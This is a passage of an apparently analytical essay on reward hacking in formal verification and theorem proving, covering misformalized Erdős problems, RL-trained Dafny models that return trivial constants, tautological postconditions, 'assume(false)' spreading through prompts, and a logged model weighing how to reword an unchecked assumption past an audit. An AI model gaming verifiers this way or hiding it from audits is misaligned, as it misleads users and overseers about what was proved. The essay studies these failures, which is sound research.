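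Errors in the source, like those in the two Erdős problems, make up only about 5% of the fixed cases. The true share may be higher, since the count includes only errors that somebody noticed, and the paper ranks source errors as the hardest to fix for a Lean expert who doesn't know the field.

Google DeepMind uses AI provers to find such faults. AlphaProof, which it trained with reinforcement learning, regularly tries to prove and disprove statements in the library, and people inspect the results. *Formal Conjectures* says that this mainly reveals misformalizations. Contributors then correct the statement and the provers try again. Corrections sometimes reach the original source. For example, several attempts to formalize Erdős-978 led to missing hypotheses being added to the problem on Bloom's website.

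The selection effect helps this cycle of runs and repairs find faults. A missing condition often makes a statement easy to prove or disprove, so a prover settles it quickly, which draws attention to the fault. But the cycle can miss a fault that replaces one hard problem with another. In an audit of 100 statements from outside the library's open category, the DeepMind team found at least 14 that did not match their sources. Seven of these were at least as hard as intended, four were impossible to prove, and only three weakened the intended claim.

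Three weak statements in 100 hardly affect the scores on that set, where the best systems prove about two thirds or more. They would matter much more on open problems. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 open statements are weaker than intended, and that a prover proves 80% of those but only 3% of the rest. It would prove 24 weakened statements and about 29 others, so about 45% of its successes would be on weakened statements. If disproofs also count, the share could be higher, because a statement that is false as written may be easy to refute.

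### Faults that a prover exposed

In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) tested provers on open problems at a similar scale. In their program, also called h1, a model revises a Lean proof until a checker accepts it or the budget runs out. They ran it on 236 open targets from Formal Conjectures and report that with GPT-5.6 Sol it settled eight (3.4%), two of them only after the researchers had repaired the statements. They list ten faulty targets in their audit, some of which h1 exposed by finding a short disproof.

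One of the ten is a version of the Poincaré conjecture about the 4-sphere, the four-dimensional counterpart of the surface of a ball. A manifold is a space that looks like ordinary space near every point. The conjecture is that any smooth manifold with the same shape as the 4-sphere in a loose sense, called homotopy equivalence, is a 4-sphere in a much stricter sense. Mathematicians usually assume that a manifold is Hausdorff, meaning that any two of its points have neighbourhoods that do not overlap. A line with two zeros in the same place is not Hausdorff, because every neighbourhood of one zero overlaps every neighbourhood of the other. The Lean statement omitted the Hausdorff condition. The 4-sphere is Hausdorff, so a non-Hausdorff manifold that is homotopy equivalent to it refutes the Lean statement but has no bearing on the real conjecture.

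Other targets let the prover write part of the statement. When the problem is to find the smallest number with some property, the Lean file has a placeholder for the answer, which the prover must fill in and prove correct. Instead of a number such as 42, the prover can enter "the smallest number with this property", which reduces the theorem to the claim that a number equals itself. *Formal Conjectures* acknowledges that Lean cannot check whether an answer is mathematically meaningful. It also gives an example in which the answer changes the question. If the number type isn't fixed, the equation 1/2 × 2 = ? has the answer 1 for fractions but 0 for natural numbers, because Lean rounds 1/2 down to 0 for natural numbers.

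Moalla and colleagues did not count answers of this kind. They fixed the answer in advance where they could, and dropped targets where fixing it would have removed the mathematical question. A placeholder for the answer leaves a model some of the freedom that a fixed statement is supposed to remove, and models that write their own formal statements have that freedom over the whole statement.

The library can also include weaker versions of a problem as legitimate targets. Erdős-138 concerns W(k), the smallest N for which every colouring of the numbers 1 to N in two colours contains k equally spaced numbers of the same colour. With h1, GPT-5.6 Sol proved that W(k)/2^k grows without limit. The main conjecture, which implies this result but does not follow from it, is that W(k)^(1/k) grows without limit, so that W(k) eventually exceeds c^k for every constant c.

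AlphaProof Nexus, another Google DeepMind system, produced similar results when its developers ran it on all 353 Erdős statements then in the library. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, point out that the nine statements it settled belong to seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously resolved. In Erdős-741, the answer depends on the meaning of "density". The system disproved the statement for one meaning and proved it for a second, and the question remains open for a third. Because the system attempted every statement, it could have produced these results without any preference for easy ones.

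### A benchmark of difficult problems

Adamczewski and Bloom built the FrontierMath Erdős benchmark to test models on problems that matter to mathematicians. From 652 open Erdős problems, Bloom selected those that seemed most interesting and difficult. Solving any one of them had to merit a paper in a high-level journal. If a problem was vague, Bloom picked the question that best captured its spirit, which was usually the hardest one. The benchmark has 68 conjectures from 65 problems. Of the Lean statements, 50 came from Formal Conjectures, and an automatic pipeline drafted the other 18, which Bloom reviewed.

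Each of five models had one attempt at every conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. To succeed, a model had to prove the conjecture or its negation in Lean, and an independent checker compared the submission with a trusted copy of the statement. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 conjectures (3%), and the other models settled none. Astra settled three more in additional attempts outside the benchmark's rules, many with larger budgets, so Adamczewski and Bloom put the number still open at 63. Across all attempts, the five solutions took over $220,000 of computing, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run alone.

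These solutions are good evidence that models can do more than find easier substitutes. One of them settles Erdős-1, a problem from 1931 that Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of n positive whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. The powers of 2 up to 2^(n−1) form such a set, and Erdős conjectured that the largest member is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra proved that the largest member can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2^n. Bloom had chosen the problem and its formal statement before the test, so Astra could not have made the task easier by reinterpreting it.

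Two of the five solutions are disproofs, so models may do well by looking for counterexamples, which are often easy to check. In July 2026, for example, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about polynomial maps, and a proof assistant verified it within a day. Liu notes that the counterexample applies to three or more dimensions, but experts care most about the two-dimensional case, which is still open.

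However, most of the solutions in these two studies are proofs rather than counterexamples. The proofs are Astra's other three solutions and all eight results that Moalla and colleagues report for h1. Both samples are small.

A counterexample is also only a rough sign of easy work, as Astra's disproof of Erdős-74 shows. The problem is about graphs in which any n vertices can be made two-colourable by removing at most f(n) edges. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that such a graph could need infinitely many colours, however slowly f(n) grows. Astra refuted this by proving that for one slowly growing f, three colours are always enough. Although the counterexample is a single function, the proof has to cover every graph that meets the condition.

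### Selective release

A company announcing discoveries can choose which results to publish, while benchmark scores also count failures. Adamczewski and Bloom, drawing on a lecture by Tao, describe announced solutions as a numerator without a denominator, since the number of attempts is missing. In August 2026 OpenAI released solutions to ten substantial open problems, each with a Lean proof. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* estimates that the tokens needed to find all ten would cost about $2,000. But Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had not said how many problems its model had tried and failed to solve.

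OpenAI disclosed how many problems it attempted for its next large release. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave an internal model about 4,000 problems and sorted the resulting 722 manuscripts into 372 groups. If each group corresponds to one problem, the release covers about 9% of the problems attempted. This figure is not comparable with Astra's 3% on FrontierMath Erdős, where Bloom picked especially hard problems and every solution needed a formal proof. According to Liu, about half of the 722 manuscripts were unverified at release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three within a day, and Liu says it revised another 14 within days.

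The 9% may also include partial answers. Retraction Watch describes the manuscripts as purported progress on 372 problems, and progress can mean a special case or a weaker bound. Liu asks mathematicians who use AI not to claim major progress on a famous conjecture when they have solved only a weak variant. Finding out how often this happened would require comparing the theorem in each manuscript with the problem OpenAI gave the model. Even if every theorem were correct, publishing only the successes would favour problems with easy solutions, just as filtering favours easy readings.

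Formal statements that predate a discovery make this comparison easier. *Formal Conjectures* reports that its existing statement of the Jacobian conjecture was used to confirm the counterexample. OpenAI also used the library's statement of the Navier–Stokes problem, almost unchanged, for its September 2026 proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down. Liu reports that people still disputed whether the formal statement captured the informal problem. The official problem offers four alternatives, and OpenAI proved the two that allow an outside force to act on the fluid. Breakdown without such a force is a stronger result, because the permitted forces include zero. Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof of this stronger result in November. The easier option had been part of the official problem for years, so OpenAI's model did not have to invent it.

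### What provers could learn from faulty statements

Training on fixed statements with no placeholders to fill cannot reinforce switching to another reading or making a weaker claim, because neither can earn the prover a reward. But a prover learns nothing from problems it never solves, so its rewards come disproportionately from the easier statements in a library, including the faulty ones. In the example with 1,000 open statements, 45% of the successes available for training would be proofs of weakened statements.

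A prover trained on those successes might learn to look for flaws before attempting the mathematics, for instance by checking whether zero or an empty set breaks the statement. This would help repair a library but would not help with a sound conjecture. Moalla and colleagues tried to discourage a related shortcut by instructing the model to attempt a disproof only with real evidence and never because a proof "feels hard". They used finished models and did not train them on the faulty statements. To test whether training creates a habit of looking for flaws, a developer could train one copy of a prover on the original library and another on a repaired version, then compare them on new statements with known faults.

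## Reinforcement learning on programs with weak specifications

For the MIT master's thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) unintentionally trained a model on faulty formal statements. The model wrote programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks code against a specification. Some specifications in the training set were so weak that trivial programs satisfied them. Tan logged some of the model's programs throughout training, so the thesis shows how they changed. The Erdős studies could not show this because they tested finished models.

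### A reward for code that verifies

Tan started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model with 7 billion parameters. Each task consisted of an English description of a programming problem, a Dafny specification, sometimes a few helper functions, and a method with an empty body for the model to fill in. Dafny marks preconditions with "requires" and postconditions with "ensures". Tan trained the model on 618 tasks and held out another 265 for validation.

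The model wrote eight programs for each training task. Each program received one of three reward levels, and a variant of GRPO made the higher-scoring ones more likely.

| Program | Reward |
|---|---|
| Builds and verifies | 1.0 |
| Builds but does not verify | 0.1 |
| Does not build, or tampers with the task | 0 |

A script checked for tampering by comparing the "requires" and "ensures" clauses in each answer with the originals and searching for commands that disable the verifier, such as "assume false". Tan did not penalize the model for moving away from its original version.

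The 0.1 reward for building lets the model learn to write valid Dafny before it can prove anything. This small reward can have a large effect because GRPO rescales rewards by how much they vary within a group. If one of eight programs builds and none verifies, that program is reinforced essentially as strongly as if it had earned 1.0.

The average validation reward, with one program per task, rose from 0.022 before training to 0.581 at step 430. By step 500 it had fallen to 0.539, while the reward on training tasks had reached 0.752. Tan interprets the gap as overfitting, meaning that the model was getting better at the tasks it was trained on but not at new ones.

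These averages are not pass rates, because they include credit for programs that only build. If a share v of the programs verify and a share b only build, the average reward is

R = v + 0.1b

Since v + b cannot exceed 1, v must lie between (R − 0.1)/0.9 and R. The best checkpoint therefore verified between 53% and 58% of the validation tasks. Before training, the model verified at most 2.2% of them and possibly none.

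### Two programs from the logs

Tan examined the model's answers to five validation tasks at successive checkpoints to see what it had learned. The amount of code it added fell quickly, and its answers soon settled into short templates similar to those at the end of training. Many of the answers consisted of a constant or a single call to a helper function.

One of the five tasks, Cowbell Packing, supplies two whole numbers, n and k, and a list. It appears to come from a programming contest, where the problem was to find the smallest box size that lets someone pack n cowbells into k boxes with at most two in each. A full specification would say that the cowbells fit into boxes of the returned size and that no smaller size would do. To prove the last part, a program's author has to rule out every other way of pairing the cowbells. But the only postcondition in the training set was

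ensures result >= 0

and the model's program returned 0. The verifier was right to accept it, since 0 is not negative, but no cowbell fits in a box of size 0.

A real solution to the packing problem could also have passed, because box sizes are never negative, but Dafny would have had to confirm that the program's loops end and that it never reads beyond the end of the list. A longer program has more ways to fail these checks. In the opening section's terms, the acceptance rate is near 1 for returning 0 and lower for solving the problem, so training makes the model more likely to return 0.

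The farm-area task is a different kind of case. It seems to describe a farm of a by b yards with two roads across it, one in each direction and each a yard wide. The roads cover a + b − 1 square yards, because they share the square where they cross, which leaves

a·b − a − b + 1

The specification includes a helper function that computes this formula, and a postcondition requires the result to equal the helper's output. The trained model's program just calls the helper.

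Tan classes both programs as specification hacking. That fits the Cowbell Packing program, but the farm program returns the right area for every valid farm, so it is not an easier substitute in the sense used here. The harm is to training, because the model earns full reward for copying from the specification and gets no practice at working out a solution.

Tan's check for tampering catches neither program. The thesis defines a "hack rate" as the share of verified answers that change the specification or use a forbidden command. The two programs do neither, so both count as honest successes.

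### Where the weak specifications came from

Tan took the tasks from *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), which describes a collection of 12,504 specifications for Dafny, Lean and Verus (a verifier for Rust). Vericoding is their term for having a language model write verified code from a formal specification. Tan's first run used tasks based on APPS, a set of Python problems with English descriptions and tests. A language model had written the Dafny versions, and a model had acted as judge in another step.

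Bursuc and colleagues generated 883 Dafny tasks from APPS and kept the 677 that compiled and met quality standards. Tan's training and validation sets also total 883 tasks, which suggests that the first run used the unfiltered collection.

Bursuc and colleagues had a model compare translated specifications with their sources, partly to catch postconditions that had become trivially true. They still found some specifications that allowed trivial solutions, either because the translation had lost information or because the human-written original was incomplete. They also inspected five random successes for each language and source. Roughly 9% of those specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations. Because they inspected only successes, these figures probably overstate the share of weak specifications in the whole collection, just as looking only at Aletheia's valid proofs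 overstated how often it misread a question.

Models exploited weak specifications in that study too, without any training on the benchmark. One Lean task was meant to sort a list and remove duplicates. Its specification required the result to be in order, and said that

x is in the result if and only if x is in the input and occurs exactly once in the result

The intended answer meets this condition. An empty list does too, because both halves of the statement are false for every x. A model returned the empty list and proved that it met the condition.

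Bursuc and colleagues regard trivial programs as correct responses to weak specifications. Their standard set-up supports that view because it gives the model no English description of the task. When the model is given only "result >= 0", nothing indicates that the program should pack cowbells. Tan's model did receive a description, but its reward depended only on the specification, so it had no incentive to follow the description when the two differed.

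### Training on better specifications

Tan then tried to repair the data. Claude Opus 4.5 rated all 2,334 Dafny tasks in the benchmark from 0 to 3 on how faithful the specification was to the description, how much of the solution it leaked, and how difficult the task was. Tan kept the 1,149 tasks that scored at least 2 for faithfulness and at least 1 for difficulty, allowing slight leakage.

The filter kept only 29% of the tasks from APPS, the lowest share from any source, compared with 49% of the whole benchmark. If Tan's validation tasks were similar, a model could have earned a reward of 0.581 without solving any tasks of the kind the filter kept. The filter's removal of 71% of the APPS tasks doesn't show that all of those had weak specifications, because it also removed easy tasks with sound ones. The thesis reports no human check of the ratings.

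Tan trained the 7B model again on 919 of the remaining tasks and held out 230. The table compares the two runs. Its last column applies the bounds derived above.

| Run | Checkpoint | Held-out reward | Tasks verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | Before training | 0.022 | 0–2.2% |
| | Best | 0.581 | 53–58% |
| | Final | 0.539 | 49–54% |
| Filtered tasks | Before training | 0.003 | 0–0.3% |
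| | Best | 0.247 | 16–25% |
| | Final | 0.097 | 0–9.7% |

The lower scores fit Tan's view that weak specifications had inflated the first run's results. But the filtered run also drew on seven more sources and required a different answer format, so the difference in scores doesn't measure the effect of weak specifications alone.

Tan attributes the second run's difficulties to a lack of useful examples. GRPO learns from a task only when the eight programs earn different rewards. Leaving aside the credit for building, if each program verifies with probability p, the chance of a mixed group is

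1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

In eight attempts, a model has a 15% chance of solving a task at least once if it solves that task 2% of the time, and a 94% chance if it solves it 30% of the time. Removing tasks that are easy only because of a weak specification therefore makes the reward more accurate but leaves a weak model less to learn from.

A shortage of examples explains slow progress better than it explains a fall in reward from 0.247 to 0.097. The model was not overfitting either, because its reward on the training tasks also fell, from 0.197 to 0.090. Both final rewards are close to 0.1, the reward for code that builds but does not verify. The model may have shifted to writing programs that nearly always build but hardly ever verify. If so, the partial credit itself created an easy substitute for verified code. Tan does not report separate build and verification rates for this run, so this is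 a guess.

### A larger model with four attempts

For the next run, Tan switched to a 30B model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and allowed up to four attempts per task. After each failure, the model received the verifier's error messages. An answer that verified on the first attempt earned 1, and each extra attempt reduced the reward by a quarter. The share of held-out tasks with a verified answer within four attempts rose from 5.4% before training to a peak of 32.5% and ended at 31.1%.

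The thesis's abstract misleadingly presents this as an improvement in the pass rate "from 9.7% to 31.1%". The 9.7% is the final staged reward of the 7B model with one attempt per task, and the 31.1% is the pass rate of a 30B model with four attempts per task. The 7B model may not have verified any tasks at that point. Tan acknowledges in the discussion that the two runs differ in model, reward and number of attempts, and that the gain is not a clean estimate of the effect of feedback.

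Part of the rise from 5.4% came from learning the answer format. At first about 70% of the validation attempts were not valid JSON, the required format, and by the end only 1–2% were invalid. The model learned much less about repairing programs. Of the 90 successful validation runs Tan logged, 87 succeeded on the first attempt. In more than half of the logged training runs that began with a failure, the model's later answers shrank to empty or nearly empty edits. In one example, an empty method body built successfully, which was enough for the 0.1 credit.

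### How strong is the evidence for drift?

Selection cannot explain the rise in the first run, because Tan compared the same model on the same validation tasks before and after training, with one program per task and no filter on the answers. Training on the reward changed the model, and the change carried over to tasks it had not seen. But those tasks came from the same collection as the training tasks, so a habit of exploiting weak specifications would have raised the validation reward, just as a real gain in skill would.

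It is less clear that training replaced good solutions with trivial ones. Almost none of the untrained model's programs passed verification, so there were few good solutions to replace. Its longer early programs may have been broken attempts at the real problem, in which case training replaced failed attempts with trivial programs that pass. That would still be drift toward answers that are easy to certify, but not a loss of ability.

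The diagnosis also rests on five of 265 prompts. Tan calls the analysis "diagnostic rather than exhaustive" and does not estimate how much of the 0.581 came from weak or leaky specifications. Since APPS problems come with tests, someone could convert the accepted programs to a suitable format and run them on those tests. The share that failed would indicate how often the verifier accepted programs that did not solve the intended problem.

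A direct test of drift would use tasks where both a trivial program and a full solution can pass verification, such as the duplicate-removal task. The experimenter would count how often the model chose each kind of program before and after training, and would train a second copy of the model on full specifications for comparison. Tan ran no such test. Cowbell Packing is one such task, but it is a single example, and the thesis does not report how often the model returned a constant at each stage.

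### An audit that overrules the verifier

In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed a reward that gives more credit for incomplete proofs and punishes tampering more heavily. Their model receives a fixed specification and has up to 20 turns to write a program and its proof, with access to the verifier throughout.

The verifier divides verification into proof obligations, separate claims such as "this index stays inside the array". Ma and colleagues count a task's obligations before the model starts, so the model cannot shorten the list by writing a program with less to prove. The basic score, between 0 and 1, is a weighted share of the obligations that the submitted program meets. A program that fully verifies gets 2 more points.

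An audit then compares the program's specification with the original and looks for commands that make the verifier assume a claim instead of proving it. The reward drops by 1 point for a changed specification and by 3 for an unproved assumption. Either one also rules out the bonus, even if the verifier accepts the program.

| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| Verifies with the original specification | 2 to 3 |
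| Partial proof with the original specification | 0 to 1 |
| Verifies with a changed specification | −1 to 0 |
| No submission | −1.5 |
| Assumes what it should prove | −2 or lower |

Partial credit for proofs can also reward easy work. If all proof obligations had equal weight, a program with no proof of its postcondition could score about as well as one that proved it for a simple case. Ma and colleagues therefore gave postconditions two to four times the weight of other obligations when the model had to write both the code and the proof.

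They trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on two sets of tasks. DafnyBench consists of human-written Dafny programs, from which they removed the code and proofs. SWE-Proof is based on real bug reports and feature requests for Python projects, and each task has a specification for Nagini, a Python verifier. The share of programs that passed both the verifier and the audit rose from 66.1% to 93.5% on held-out DafnyBench tasks, and from 56.3% to 100% on SWE-Proof. These results are from the best checkpoints, with help from a second model that specializes in proofs. Without that help, the best results were 88.7% and 87.5%.

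In a control experiment on DafnyBench, Ma and colleagues replaced the detailed score with 1 for a sound, verified program and 0 for anything else. The model then reached only 71.0%. The comparison supports Tan's point about scarce examples.

Training also made the models less likely to rewrite specifications they had been told to leave alone. Before training, 10% to 45% of submissions on DafnyBench failed the audit for this reason, depending on model size. The rate fell for every model and approached zero for the largest. RLVR can therefore make models less likely to substitute an easier specification when the reward doesn't favor doing so.

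The answers got shorter here too, from about 3,950 to 1,300 tokens on DafnyBench code generation, but the submitted programs remained complete. The model had stopped restating the specification and describing its plans. This result is compatible with Tan's, which measured only the code and not the surrounding text. However, a drop in length alone is poor evidence that a model has begun to exploit its reward.

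In one logged episode, the task was faulty because no program could satisfy its specification. The model worked this out and inserted an unchecked assumption, and the verifier then reported that everything was proved. The audit turned the bonus into a penalty. On the next turn, the model considered whether a differently worded assumption would get past the audit.

The audit checks that the specification is unchanged, so it does not catch one that was weak from the start. A program that returned 0 for Cowbell Packing would earn full marks. Human-written specifications can be weak too. Tan's filter rejected about a third of the tasks that the vericoding benchmark had derived from DafnyBench, though some of these may just have been easy. Ma and colleagues do not measure how many of their verified programs were trivial.

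Ma and colleagues come closest to checking the intended task with SWE-Proof, where they also asked the model to fix the actual Python project. They evaluated each fix with the project's own tests, which the model could not see. The share of held-out issues resolved rose from 59.6% to 72.5%, and the share of Nagini programs that fully verified rose from 76.1% to 88.1%. The gap between 72.5% and 88.1% does not measure weak specifications, because the verifier checks the Nagini program and the tests check the separate fix. The reward in this experiment also included test results on the training issues. To learn whether the verifier's reward alone improves the fixes, they would have to remove the test results from the reward and use them only for the final evaluation.

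## Models that write the specification they must prove

The weak specifications in Tan's experiment came with the tasks. When a model writes the specification as well as the program or the proof, it can introduce the weakness itself. A good reason to give models this job is that writing specifications by hand is slow. *Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that two computer scientists can need about 220 hours to specify 50 entry-level programs.

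### Why weaker specifications are easier to meet

A stronger specification has a weaker precondition, so the program must handle more inputs, and a stronger postcondition, so fewer outputs are acceptable. Formally, a specification with precondition P and postcondition Q is at least as strong as one with P′ and Q′ when

P′ implies P, and P′ and Q together imply Q′

Any program that meets the stronger specification also meets the weaker one, which may admit other programs too. If an input satisfies P′, it also satisfies P, so the program's output satisfies Q and therefore Q′.

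Suppose the task is to return the maximum of a non-empty list of non-negative numbers. Here are three possible postconditions, from weakest to strongest.

| Postcondition | Outputs it allows for [5, 3, 7] | Simplest program that passes |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any number | Return −1 |
| The result is not negative | 0 or any positive number | Return 0 |
| The result is in the list, and nothing in the list is larger | 7 | Find the maximum |

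A correct program passes with all three postconditions, so a reward for verification alone gives the model no reason to write the third. Wrong programs pass only with the first two, so the reward favours those two if the model sometimes makes mistakes. The model can also weaken the specification by making the precondition too strict. If the precondition requires the list to have exactly one item, a program that returns the first item meets even the full postcondition.

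The example in the opening section assumed that the easy reading passed more often. When one specification is weaker than another for the same programs, logically it must pass at least as often.

### When a stronger claim is easier to prove

The argument assumes a verifier that can prove every true claim, but no real verifier can. Provers sometimes need to prove a stronger claim than the original one. For example, the sum of the first n odd numbers is always a perfect square. A step-by-step proof would have to show that the total is still a square after adding the next odd number, 2n + 1, but adding 2n + 1 to an arbitrary square usually doesn't give another square. The stronger claim that the total is exactly n² is easy to prove, because n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)².

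Programs with loops raise the same difficulty. Dafny and the Rust verifier Verus rely on loop invariants, which are statements that hold before the loop starts and after every pass. An invariant can be true but too weak for the verifier to prove that each pass preserves it. *EXVERUS* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that repairs failed Verus proofs by looking for counterexamples. In a failed proof for a program that finds the maximum of a list, the system found a state in which the list was [−1, −1] and the running maximum was 0. No real run reaches that state, but the invariants did not rule it out, so the system classed them as too weak.

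This exception mostly applies to statements inside a proof. It also applies to the specifications of helper functions, because Dafny checks a call using only the helper's specification, and a specification that guarantees nothing doesn't help verify the caller. But no other code depends on the outermost program's postcondition, which is the one the user cares about, so proving the program gives a model no reason to strengthen it.

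### Verified programs with no postcondition

In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) measured how much had been proved about a set of verified programs. Using Claude Opus 4.7, they reproduced an existing pipeline in which a model writes a program in Dafny, repairs it if verification fails, and translates it into Python. They drew ten samples for each of the 164 tasks in HumanEval, and Dafny accepted 99.1% of the samples.

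Of the accepted samples, 94.7% had no postcondition, 3.4% had a postcondition that wasn't tied to a predicate or function from the specification, and only 1.9% had one that was. A predicate is a named condition, such as "is the maximum of this list". On two other sets of Python tasks, the share with a tied postcondition was 2.7% and 2.3%.

Most of the programs still worked, and 92.6% of the HumanEval samples passed the original tests, so the shortcut was in the specifications rather than the code. Without a postcondition, Dafny still makes its routine checks on loops and list bounds, but it does not prove that the program returns the right result, which a user might assume "verified" means.

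The prompt probably explains much of the gap. Its worked example has a method with no postcondition, followed by test cases written as "expect" statements, which Dafny assumes are true during verification and checks only when the program runs. Claude's samples had the same form. Vempaty and colleagues did not isolate the prompt's effect, and they warn that a postcondition with no tie to a named predicate isn't necessarily empty. For example, "the result is twice the input" names no predicate but still constrains the result. Naming a predicate also adds no constraint if the predicate is always true.

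The final filter can't explain why so few samples have postconditions, because Dafny rejected only 15 of the 1,640 samples. Even if all 15 had postconditions, the share would have been about 6% before filtering, compared with 5.3% after it. Earlier repairs may have removed some postconditions. The low share also isn't evidence of drift, since the study did not train a model.

Vempaty and colleagues also built a pipeline that rejects any component whose postcondition lacks the tie. It still produced verified Rust programs that failed hidden tests, 124 of 1,080 (11.5%) on one benchmark and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) on another. A predicate named "MaxCorrect" that requires only a non-negative result would satisfy the rule, and a program that returns 0 would verify. The failures could also come from the translation into Rust or from faulty tests, so these percentages do not measure how often the specifications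 were weak.

### Training on verification alone

In *Re:Form*, Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models to add specifications and loop invariants to finished Dafny programs. The code was fixed, so the models could earn more reward only by changing what they claimed about it.

The dataset had about 20,000 programs, most of them translated from Python. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a reference specification for each, and Dafny confirmed that the code met it. Yan and colleagues first trained the models briefly to imitate 3,000 examples, then trained them by reinforcement learning on another 4,500 and evaluated them on 512 held-out programs.

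They compared two rewards. The first rewarded valid syntax and specifications that Dafny could verify. The second also rewarded specifications that were at least as strong as the reference. Dafny checked this using the two implications above. The table shows results for two model sizes. Its last column gives the share of verified specifications that were strong, assuming that every strong one also verified.

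| Model | Reinforcement learning | Verified | At least as strong as the reference | Strong share of verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None yet | 41.6% | 22.1% | 53% |
| | Verification only | 86.0% | 27.0% | 31% |
| | Verification and strength | 72.4% | 40.4% | 56% |
| 14B | None yet | 62.9% | 34.2% | 54% |
| | Verification only | 92.6% | 37.3% | 40% |
| | Verification and strength | 85.9% | 55.3% | 64% |

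For the 14B model, the verification reward raised the share of verified specifications by 29.7 percentage points but the share of strong ones by only 3.1. About nine-tenths of the increase therefore came from specifications that fell short of the reference or that Dafny could not show matched it. The proportion is about the same for the 1.5B model.

Some of the weak specifications included postconditions that are true of any program. One model added postconditions such as "abc" == "abc" and 123 > 122, and in another case a postcondition required a list's length to be at least 0. Yan and colleagues also observed the model leaving out clauses that Dafny could not verify. Leaving out a false clause improves the specification, and leaving out a true one that is hard to prove weakens it, but the reward is the same.

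This is better evidence of drift than Tan's thesis offers, because the difference in results came from the choice of reward. Training with both rewards started from the same fine-tuned model, and the evaluation compared raw answers on the same unseen programs. The share of the 14B model's answers that verified but fell short of the reference rose from 28.7% to 55.3% with the verification reward, and was 30.6% with the combined one.

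It is less clear that the model stopped writing strong specifications it would have written before training. According to the paper, the share of strong specifications kept falling during training on verification alone, but in its final results that share is slightly above the starting point for every model size. The training seems mainly to have replaced failed specifications with weak ones. Training may similarly have replaced broken programs with trivial ones in Tan's model.

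The combined reward's advantage comes partly from the evaluation using the same test of strength as the reward. On 300 harder programs that chain several functions together, a 14B model trained with the combined reward and extra regularization still improved, writing specifications at least as strong as the reference 7.7% of the time, up from 4.7% before reinforcement learning. Yan and colleagues do not report how the verification-only model did on these programs.

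### Weak specifications that spread through examples

A model's outputs can drift towards weak claims even if its weights stay fixed. *AlphaVerus* (Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck, 2024) used Llama 3.1 70B to translate Dafny programs, including their specifications, into Verus. It then used the successful translations as examples in the prompts for later rounds.

When they removed the filters on these translations and ran the process on 100 programs, one early translation contained "assume (false)", a debugging command that makes Verus accept anything. The command spread through the examples until the model used it in every program. This was tampering, which a text search like Tan's can catch. But blocking such commands led to subtler problems, including trivial specifications and small gaps in the translated specifications. The model itself never changed, but the process selected bad examples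 and put them in its prompts.

Aggarwal and colleagues therefore used three filters. Fixed rules caught forbidden commands and trivial preconditions, and a language model compared each translation with its source. Another model tried to satisfy the new specification with a trivial program, such as one that returns an empty array. If that program verified, the specification was too weak, and the researchers discarded the translation.

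Some weak specifications seem to have survived. When Yang and colleagues later used a dataset from this project to test proof repair, they found that many tasks had tautological preconditions and postconditions that made them trivial to verify. They asked a language model five times, with slightly different prompts, whether each task was trivial, and kept the 67 tasks that a majority of the answers judged nontrivial. They don't report how many tasks they started with, so the rate of weak specifications is unknown.

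### Translating theorems into Lean

The weakening argument also applies to mathematics, where a theorem's hypotheses act as preconditions and its conclusion as a postcondition. Adding a hypothesis or weakening the conclusion can only make a theorem easier to prove. The misformalized open problems had fixed statements, but a model that translates a theorem from English into Lean writes both the statement and the proof.

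Current systems often get the theorem statement wrong. *AIPROVER* (Jana, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) tested 39 systems on 771 research-level theorems, with four attempts at each. Claude Code, a coding agent running Claude Opus 5, produced a file that Lean accepted for 92.2% of the theorems. It produced a complete proof of the right theorem for only 41.9%, as judged by other language models. Some of the gap may come from statements that were too strong or simply different, so the gap does not measure how often the system weakened a theorem.

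Jana and colleagues point out that developers train most Lean translators on Lean's yes-or-no verdict, so a proof of the wrong theorem counts as a success. Their system, AIProver, requires a statement that neither adds assumptions nor drops conditions. During training, automatic Lean tactics try to derive the model's theorem from a reference theorem and the reference from the model's. If both derivations succeed, the theorems match. If only one succeeds, the model's theorem is weaker or stronger than the reference and receives partial credit.

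| Lean file | Neither direction works | One direction works | Both directions work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfinished proof | 0.15 | 0.325 | 0.50 |
| Finished proof | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 to 1 |

An unfinished proof of the right theorem earns a reward of 0.50, which is more than a finished proof of an unrelated theorem earns but less than the 0.60 for a finished proof of a weaker one. If the model always finishes the weaker proof, attempting the right theorem earns a higher average reward only when the model can prove it at least 20% to 25% of the time, depending on the bonus for a proof of suitable length. For the hardest theorems, the reward therefore still favours weakening the statement, though far less than a yes-or-no verdict would.

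Training did not make the statements worse overall. Before training, the base model in an improved software set-up produced files that Lean accepted for 84.4% of the theorems, and complete proofs of the right theorem for 22.6%. After training, the figures were 94.8% and 36.7%. These gains can't all be attributed to the reward, because Jana and colleagues also changed the software further during training and taught the model to represent matching English and Lean texts similarly. They did not train a second copy of the model rewarded only on whether Lean accepted its files.

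The best result came from using AIProver as a helper for Claude Code. AIProver searches for proofs, while Claude Code compares each returned statement with the English original and corrects it if necessary before requesting another proof. This combination proved the right theorem in 79.8% of cases. The agent that checks the statement doesn't have to find the proof, so an easier theorem helps it less.

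### What each remedy misses

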